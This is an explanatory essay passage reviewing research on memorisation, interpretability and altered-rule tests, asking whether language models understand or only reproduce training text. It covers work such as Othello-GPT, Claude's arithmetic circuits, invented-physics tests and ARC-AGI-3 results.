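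Morris and colleagues describe their estimate of this capacity as a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use a network's weights. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* makes the same reservation about its own lower estimate. A model that stores each weight in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues found that increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so models seem to use little of the extra space for storage.

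In an experiment with repeated excerpts, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models recalled text near the beginning of an excerpt much better than text further in, and that a model with 3 billion parameters had better recall than one with 1 billion. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models can also memorize text by combining several partly overlapping passages. A search for exact duplicates in the training text may therefore underestimate how often a model encountered something in training.

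A model can also reproduce a passage without having stored it. Morris and colleagues trained small models on text from which they had removed duplicates, and tested whether the models could complete passages from it. As the amount of training text grew, the success rate fell to almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen, which was above zero. The remaining successes were therefore no evidence of memorisation, since the models could guess some endings from the beginning, as most people can guess what follows "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". Guessing can explain how a model completes short, predictable passages, but not how it reproduces a whole novel.

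### What word counts can settle

Wording can be new without being good. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, had 26 professional writers judge expressions in stories from the *New Yorker* and in passages by language models. They counted an expression as creative if a writer found it original and thought it made sense both by itself and in context. In about 91% of the judgements on the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, the expression did not count as creative.

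That figure understates how useful unusual wording is as a guide to creativity. Creative expressions were rare in the whole sample, and the writers found only 7% of expressions original. An expression whose wording was one standard deviation more unusual had almost twice the odds of counting as creative. But new wording was neither enough nor always necessary. GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was new but didn't work in context. One of the human stories had "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer judged creative although it uses very common word sequences.

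A small follow-up used five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that an expression counted as creative were about half as high for these models as for humans. Developers have since released much stronger models, and *New Yorker* fiction is a high standard, so we can infer little from this result about how current models compare with most people who write.

Counting word sequences refutes the crudest form of the claim that language models only parrot text, which is that they play back stored sentences. Even in text from the weak models of 2021, most sequences of five or more words were new. Counts can also show where a model copies, which matters to a novelist whose book it can recite. They give some support to the complaint that models prefer common phrases, although the size of that preference depends on the settings, the reference text and whose writing the models are compared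 with.

They don't show whether a result is new to its subject, which takes someone who knows the field to judge, or whether it is new to the model. The numbers 62 and 63 both occur countless times in any large training text, so neither would count as new wording in an answer to "27 + 35". A fluent explanation of ordinary addition could contain many new word sequences yet require nothing the model hadn't already seen done. To find out whether a model has gone beyond the procedures in its training text, researchers have to examine how it reaches its answer, or set a task like the sum in base nine, where the familiar procedure gives the wrong answer.

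## What researchers find inside the models

A model that answers "62" to "27 + 35" may have stored that sum during training or added the numbers. Researchers can tell which only by examining the steps between the question and the answer. They can record every value that the network calculates in each layer, known as its activations. The hard part is working out what, if anything, these activations represent and whether the answer depends on it.

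### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest method is probing. Researchers run many sentences through a model, record the activations at one layer, and label each sentence with some property, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. Then they train a small separate program, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about that property.

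However, the model may not use that information. A practised listener could estimate a car's speed from the sound of its engine, but muffling the sound wouldn't slow the car down. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers perform an intervention, which means they change the model's activations and see how its output changes. Millière and Buckner describe an intervention involving grammar. A model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, it got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it had been relying on that information.

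Erasing information from a model leaves some doubt about whether the model used it, since almost any damage to a network makes it worse at something. Replacing one piece of information with another is more convincing if the output changes as the researchers predicted.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) carried out such an intervention in *Emergent World Representations*, using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

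Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its only tokens were the names of the 60 squares that are empty at the start. It never received the rules, a picture of the board, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games. In new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

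To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained it again without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games. The model's error rate on the excluded games was still only 0.02%, so it was not relying on memorised games. It may still have seen some of the positions in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

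*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with a story about a crow. The crow sits outside a window, where it can hear people call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves itself, nearly all of them legal. Then someone finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current game. Finding the seeds is like probing a model. To learn whether the crow relies on the seeds, someone would have to swap one and check whether the crow's next call changes.

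Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They tried a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, and a two-layer probe, which is a small neural network. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

| Othello-GPT | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe errors | Two-layer probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
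| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Two-layer probes did badly on the untrained network, so most of the computation needed to work out the board must have happened in the trained network. This comparison matters because a two-layer probe is powerful enough that it might have worked out the board itself.

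Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations until the probe read one square differently. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the network partly restored the original board from information about the real moves. Such a change could, for example, make the disc at D5 white after the opening move C5, which turns it black. White can normally reply to C5 at C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white, White could play at B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but not at C6. No legal game reaches that position.

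The researchers tested 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't, counting as errors the legal moves that the model missed and the illegal ones it predicted. The model made 0.12 errors per position on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. If it had ignored the edits, it would have made 2.68 and 2.59. Its predictions therefore followed the edited board even when no sequence of moves in its training data could have produced that board, which a table of move sequences couldn't do.

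The linear probe had done poorly because of the labels it was trained on. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With those labels, a linear probe reads the board well, and simple edits to the activations steer the model's predictions. Storing the board this way is convenient because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. The result also shows that a probe can miss information in a model when researchers assume the wrong categories.

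The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT represents the board, but it doesn't seem to work it out as a person would. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses a 2024 study in which Jennifer Lin and three colleagues examined the network's individual neurons. One neuron applies roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is usually right because a move at A4 often traps the discs beside it. It is wrong when the move captured discs in another direction but not along this line, and later layers then usually correct the mistake. The neuron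 doesn't apply the rule anywhere else on the board.

Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that each very reliably detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Their best guess was that the model relies on a large collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact method. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search by fitting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron.

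The network's design may partly explain why it works this way. A person following a game updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. The board after move 30 isn't ready until the later layers, so the network can't start from it when processing move 31. It has to rebuild the position from the moves in a few steps, and combining many rules that are usually right is one way to do so.

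This finding is compatible with the board edits. The local rules explain how the model computes the board, and the edits show that it then uses the board to choose moves. But local rules can have gaps. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58.

The version trained on championship games has much larger gaps. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier test, led by the computer scientist Keyon Vafa, in which this version predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games can predict well in the positions they reach without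 learning rules that work in other positions. Human writing is more like the championship games than the random ones, since writers also leave out most of what they could say.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Othello-GPT learned only from game moves, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial chatbot model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They chose Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons in such a model take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million units called features. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced how the features affected each other on a given prompt, then checked the result by intervening in the original model.

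For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently used the state as an intermediate step, although Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model was combining reasoning with a shortcut.

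To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at a total near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. It registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up that such a sum ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

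The model can find the sum from a rough estimate and the last digit because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one possible answer. It doesn't carry a 1 in either calculation. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits. Those 100 pairs give the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so the model doesn't have to store each sum separately.

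When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because adding improved its predictions. So the description of a parrot fits the model's explanation rather well, but not its addition. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about that method.

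The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. That year is the volume number plus the year before the journal began. Those numbers end in 6 and 9, so the year ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, it predicted 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Word sequences alone would be a poor explanation for this, since the passages share almost no wording.

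Another test used a medical case similar to the hospital report that Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that predicting text requires knowledge of the patient. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and had the model choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose decreased appetite instead, a symptom that fits a gallbladder problem.

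These examples come from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even in those cases it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in this model, but not how much of its behaviour depends on them.

### Counting characters

Many documents have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts their text has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose the limit is 40 characters and a line so far reads "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42, so the line must break. People can see that a line is nearly full, but a model receives only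 tokens and has to learn how long each one is.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the line, compares it with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. It represents the count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. When the researchers moved the count to a different point on the curve, the model changed its prediction about the line break. When they removed those six dimensions, its predictions got much worse at line breaks but hardly changed elsewhere.

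The model doesn't store the count along a straight line, even though a linear probe had already predicted the count very well. The probe's R², which measures how closely predictions match the true values, was 0.985, where 1 is a perfect match. So even a very accurate probe may not show how a model represents something.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander uses the line-break study to argue against calling models mere predictors. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction, yet the model does it by measuring and comparing lengths, which supports his point. But counting characters is a narrow skill, and models can learn it from the enormous number of line breaks in their training texts.

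### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity.

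Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999 in solar systems that were not in its training data.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

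$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output forces, giving it the true values at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When they repeated the procedure with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

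Vafa and colleagues took precautions to make sure the task was possible. A light planet and a heavier one follow the same path around a much larger sun, so the path doesn't reveal the planet's mass, which the force depends on. For our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. In the larger test, they supplied the true force at two points in each new system, and a model that knew the law could have worked out the rest from one. Simulations of two bodies with similar masses also gave a nonsensical formula.

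The comparison model had an advantage because it received the relevant quantities directly. The result means that whatever the transformer had learned about orbits didn't lead it to Newton's law when it had to learn about forces. The transformer may still have contained information about those quantities.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to simpler worlds. In one, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and moves left or right. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. They gave each position a random label, trained the model on a few labelled sequences, and checked whether it gave the same label to sequences that ended in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a transformer scored 0.48, although every move it ranked first was legal. In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 at treating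 identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained network. It did worse than that network at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether training a model to predict moves helps it with other questions about the board. When they trained game-playing models to output the whole board, the answers often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. They suggest that the models group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that predicting moves requires. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

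The main reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026), traces part of the failure to the way the orbit model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so before training the model had no information that interval 3,000 lies beside interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned the order only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, from which a model can't calculate distances accurately.

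The researchers trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the models more robust. When a model had the previous 100 positions as input, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9), so this model had learned something like Kepler's account. When a model had only the last two positions, they could instead read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999).

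Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short interval Δt,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A model that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

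So transformers can learn something like Newton's account, but Liu and colleagues got this result by limiting how much of the past the model had access to, a restriction that suits Newton's equations. With access to more of the past, the model used ellipses, which also gave better long-range predictions. The researchers also simplified the problem by using one planet, one time interval and a sun of fixed mass. Their linear probes showed that the force was present in the activations, but not that the model used it. Intervening on the force, or repeating the test with new solar systems, would give stronger evidence.

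### What a partial model can do

In the Othello and Dallas experiments, parts of each model's calculations correspond to what its tokens describe. This refutes one reading of Bender and colleagues' description of language models as working "without any reference to meaning". The experiments don't test whether understanding requires contact with real discs or real cities.

The same evidence gives less support to the idea that good prediction requires a full model of the world. A model can predict an orbit using just an ellipse, and it can sometimes find a legal Othello move even when its internal representation of the board is partly wrong. A model can therefore be nearly perfect at its training task and still do badly at a closely related one, as critics who expect success only near the training material would predict. It is harder to say how often this happens in the leading models of 2026,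 because the orbit and Othello networks were tiny by comparison and each learned from a single kind of data.

Claude's method of addition works for sums that were not in its training data, including those that are only implicit in references and tables. But its look-up for the last digit works only in base ten. For 27 + 35, it gives a last digit of 2, while the correct last digit in base nine is 3. To get that right, a model would need a different look-up, or would have to detect the change of base and convert the result.

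## Tests with altered or invented rules

In base nine, 27 + 62 is 100. The right column adds up to nine, so it carries a one, which brings the left column to nine as well. Someone who adds in base ten out of habit will answer 89, which isn't a base-nine number because base nine has no digit 9.

Researchers can change one rule of a familiar subject in this way to test a model without examining its internals. A model that answers 100 has done more than apply the usual procedure, unless its training data included an article about such tests that contains this sum.

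In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave models two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. They also checked that the models knew what a base was by asking which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. Without this check, they couldn't tell whether a model might have failed the sums because it didn't understand the instruction.

Researchers changed the rules of 11 tasks, including arithmetic. GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 could do the altered tasks to some extent, but less well than the originals. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the finding as evidence that the models have some abstract ability but rely heavily on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily. The finding supported critics such as Marcus, who expect models to fail on material unlike their training data. But these 2023 models are now several generations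 old.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

McCoy and colleagues predicted another effect of habit in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A model trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in a task like counting, where that should make no difference. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) \propto p(\text{question}\mid\text{answer})\times p(\text{answer})$$

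Suppose a model counts a list of 29 letters imprecisely, so that its count alone makes 29 only three times as likely as 30. If "30" is ten times as common as "29" in the training text, the model will still give 30 the higher probability, by ten to three.

The figures above are invented, but GPT-4 did behave like this. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. It decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

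The formula also suggests that the effect should fade when the evidence for the correct answer is strong. If a model counts so carefully that the evidence favours 29 by a million to one, a tenfold preference for "30" hardly matters. Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and going through a list letter by letter can provide such evidence. GPT-4's 17% is therefore a poor guide to whether a current model can count to 29.

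Irrelevant details can also trigger a habit. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, rewrote school math problems, and one variant, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that looks relevant but isn't. In a problem of this kind, Ana picks 20 plums on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's plums are small. She has 50 plums, but a model may subtract the five and answer 45, because school problems rarely include a number that the solver should ignore.

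In the worst case, accuracy on this variant fell by more than 60 percentage points. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) cites the drop as evidence that models can get standard problems right largely by matching symbols. Leading models now solve nearly all the school problems that *GSM-Symbolic* was based on, so we can no longer learn much from a high score on the originals.

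### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models trained to reason failed abruptly once such puzzles grew beyond a certain size. The model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and failed with nine. The rules were the same, so it seems that a model that had learned the general procedure should have been able to solve the larger puzzle too.

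*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure, in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, listed correct moves for seven disks until move 23, when it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It then listed 40 more moves and wrote at move 63 that it had finished. A puzzle with six disks would take 63 moves.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test didn't distinguish between solving a puzzle and writing out a very long answer. Even at five tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would take more than 160,000 tokens, and models can write only a limited amount. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and two other models did very well with 15 disks, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

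The critics also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three. Marking a model wrong for failing to solve an impossible puzzle doesn't measure its reasoning.

Both objections are right, but they don't explain all of Apple's results. The models also failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and on a puzzle with checkers that takes 24. Another objection is that a long answer gives the random choice of tokens many chances to go wrong. To answer it, Apple's researchers turned the randomness off. DeepSeek-R1 still failed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it started failing with one disk fewer than before.

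That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes when it always picks its most likely token. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer, it will complete 127 moves in 88% of attempts but 1,023 moves, the number needed for ten disks, in only 36%. A steady error rate therefore produces a decline that looks much like a missing ability, though it can't easily explain failure on an 11-move puzzle.

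A wrong answer may mean the model lacks an ability, has it but uses it unreliably, or was given a faulty test. If the model succeeds on some attempts, as DeepSeek-R1 did with eight disks, it can do the task but not reliably. If it succeeds after researchers remove a restriction unrelated to the problem, such as a length limit, the test was at fault.

The models' success in writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is also weaker evidence than it seems. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the training text surely contains that program many times. Writing it shows that a model has a correct general solution, but not that it could find one on its own. A better test would change a rule, for example by forbidding direct moves between the two outer pegs. With three disks, the shortest solution then takes 26 moves instead of 7, and the usual program breaks the new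 rule on its first move or soon after.

### Worlds with different physics

*NewtonBench* (2025) alters the operators or exponents in known laws of physics, so that remembering the real law doesn't help. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds, some with unfamiliar kinds of gravity, in which a model has to discover the laws of motion.

Zhang used only three worlds but tested separate steps of the reasoning. In the simplest, Newton's law F = ma becomes F = mv, so force determines speed instead of acceleration. A block reaches full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go. The model never sees this law. It gets 12 everyday descriptions of what happens and goes through four stages:

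1. It works out a set of rules that explains the observations.
2. It rewrites the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them.
3. It predicts what will happen in new situations.
4. It reviews its work and identifies any mistakes.

Each stage runs in a new session, where the model sees only the final text from earlier stages. To pass a trial, the model must succeed at the first three stages and get every prediction right. In two of the worlds, the model's rules must also be well organised. Zhang scored the review separately. Each model had five trials in each world.

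| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flawed trials in which the review reported no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 9 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 15 |

The overall results understate how well the models handled F = mv. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Without the requirement for tidy rules, the three models would have passed 9 of 15 trials instead of 6.

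Zhang attributes four of Gemini's failures to its falling back on F = ma. But in three of those four trials, Gemini predicted new situations correctly, which is hard to explain if it was using Newton's law. The test also bans words such as "acceleration" and "friction" from the answers, even when a model uses them only to say that they don't apply. Some answers may therefore have failed because of their wording.

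Aristotle's physics is a different kind of challenge because the training text contains it, mostly as an example of a mistake. Under its rules, heavy things fall faster than light ones and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In one trial, Claude lost marks partly for promising not to "silently import a standard-physics answer", such as a feather falling just like an iron ball, although the same promise from a student would show that she understood the assignment.

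Other mistakes were more serious. Gemini twice predicted that an arrow would drop straight down as soon as it left the bow. A habit of giving Newton's answers doesn't explain this, because Newton's physics doesn't predict it. Gemini seems to have applied the rule about carts to arrows without finding the extra rule that Aristotle's followers needed for them.

In Decay World, every measurable quantity of every object loses 1% of its value each second. If a weight on a spring starts out swinging 10 cm, it swings only about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because 10 × 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 3.7. The same rate applies to the temperature of a cup, the rotation of a top and the size of an orbit.

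The models made 60 numerical predictions about this world. All 60 had the right direction, which is easy to get when everything shrinks, and 37 also had the right size. In the other 23, the models typically assumed that the decay applied to energy and calculated everything else from that. In real physics, a spring's energy depends on the square of how far it swings, so if the swing loses 1% a second, the energy loses about 2%. A model that applies this 2% rate to a hot cup will predict that it cools twice as fast as it should.

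This is strong evidence of habit, since the models often stated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old physics. The score of 0 out of 15 is less informative. If errors were independent, a model that got 37 of 60 numerical predictions right would get all four in a trial right only about one time in seven, even if it never failed at another stage.

The marking had problems too. Two language models judged each answer, and when they disagreed too often, a person settled the disputed cases. In Decay World, the OpenAI judge was supposed to look for exact banned words, but in 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts it cited a word that wasn't in the answer or wasn't on the list. The person corrected these verdicts, but the judge had itself failed to follow an unusual rule. All 45 trials used models, so we can't tell how many people would pass.

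### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions consistently. Its 544 questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Some text questions require a model to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning, or to suppress the answer it would naturally give.

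The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family. The best model scored 92.4% on that stricter measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

These five models could do the tasks, but not reliably. In every family, each model got at least one right answer within four tries. The lower figure doesn't mean that small changes confuse them, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right will get all four right only 89% of the time, even if it finds every variant equally easy. This gap is much smaller than the drop of more than 60 points that an irrelevant detail caused in 2024, though the two tests use different questions.

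Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the scores understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A model that misreads the colour of a letter in a photo may still be following the rule correctly.

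Consistency matters in practice, because someone who uses a model to process thousands of forms will notice a 3% error rate. People also make mistakes when they count mugs or read signs, so the models' scores should be compared with people's consistency rather than with 100%.

### Games without instructions

In the first two versions of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new grid. In a simple invented example, each input contains a blue square and a red square, and in the output the blue square has moved sideways until it touches the red one. The solver then gets a grid with the two squares in new places and has to draw the output. The real puzzles are harder, and each has its own rule.

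*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post, gives the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 60%. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, using a system that ran without internet access. Three other teams passed 85%.

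ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and can learn what the guards do only by trying things.

At first, leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that gave up a correct idea or failed to drop a wrong one. Models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

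| Model | What it could keep between turns | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chose to write | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when long | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when long | 100% |

Part of the early failure came from how the test was run. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software running the test kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With these changes, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

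*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws a sceptical conclusion from the similar gap in GPT-6 Astra's scores. The model scored 62.7% with only its own notes and 99.9% with a harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. The harness did make that difference, but it contained no solutions. It gave the model access to what the model itself had already worked out, as people have when they play. The model had to work out the rules in both cases, and even its lower score was far above those of models from the spring, which had scored less than 1%.

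ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* sets the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning available, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level, so it probably overstates how well the public played. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models might solve the games but would need far more trial and error than people.

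The model's notes suggest how it did this. It described each game in its own shorthand, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize also let it write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze in tu93, then added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It checked those predictions against what happened on the screen.

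*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar system that uses an openly available model. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. The system didn't adjust the model's weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about them was in its notes and its current text.

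These results also show that the invented-physics test is out of date. Two of the three models Zhang tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models might still calculate with ordinary physics in Decay World, but the older models' scores are weak evidence that they would.

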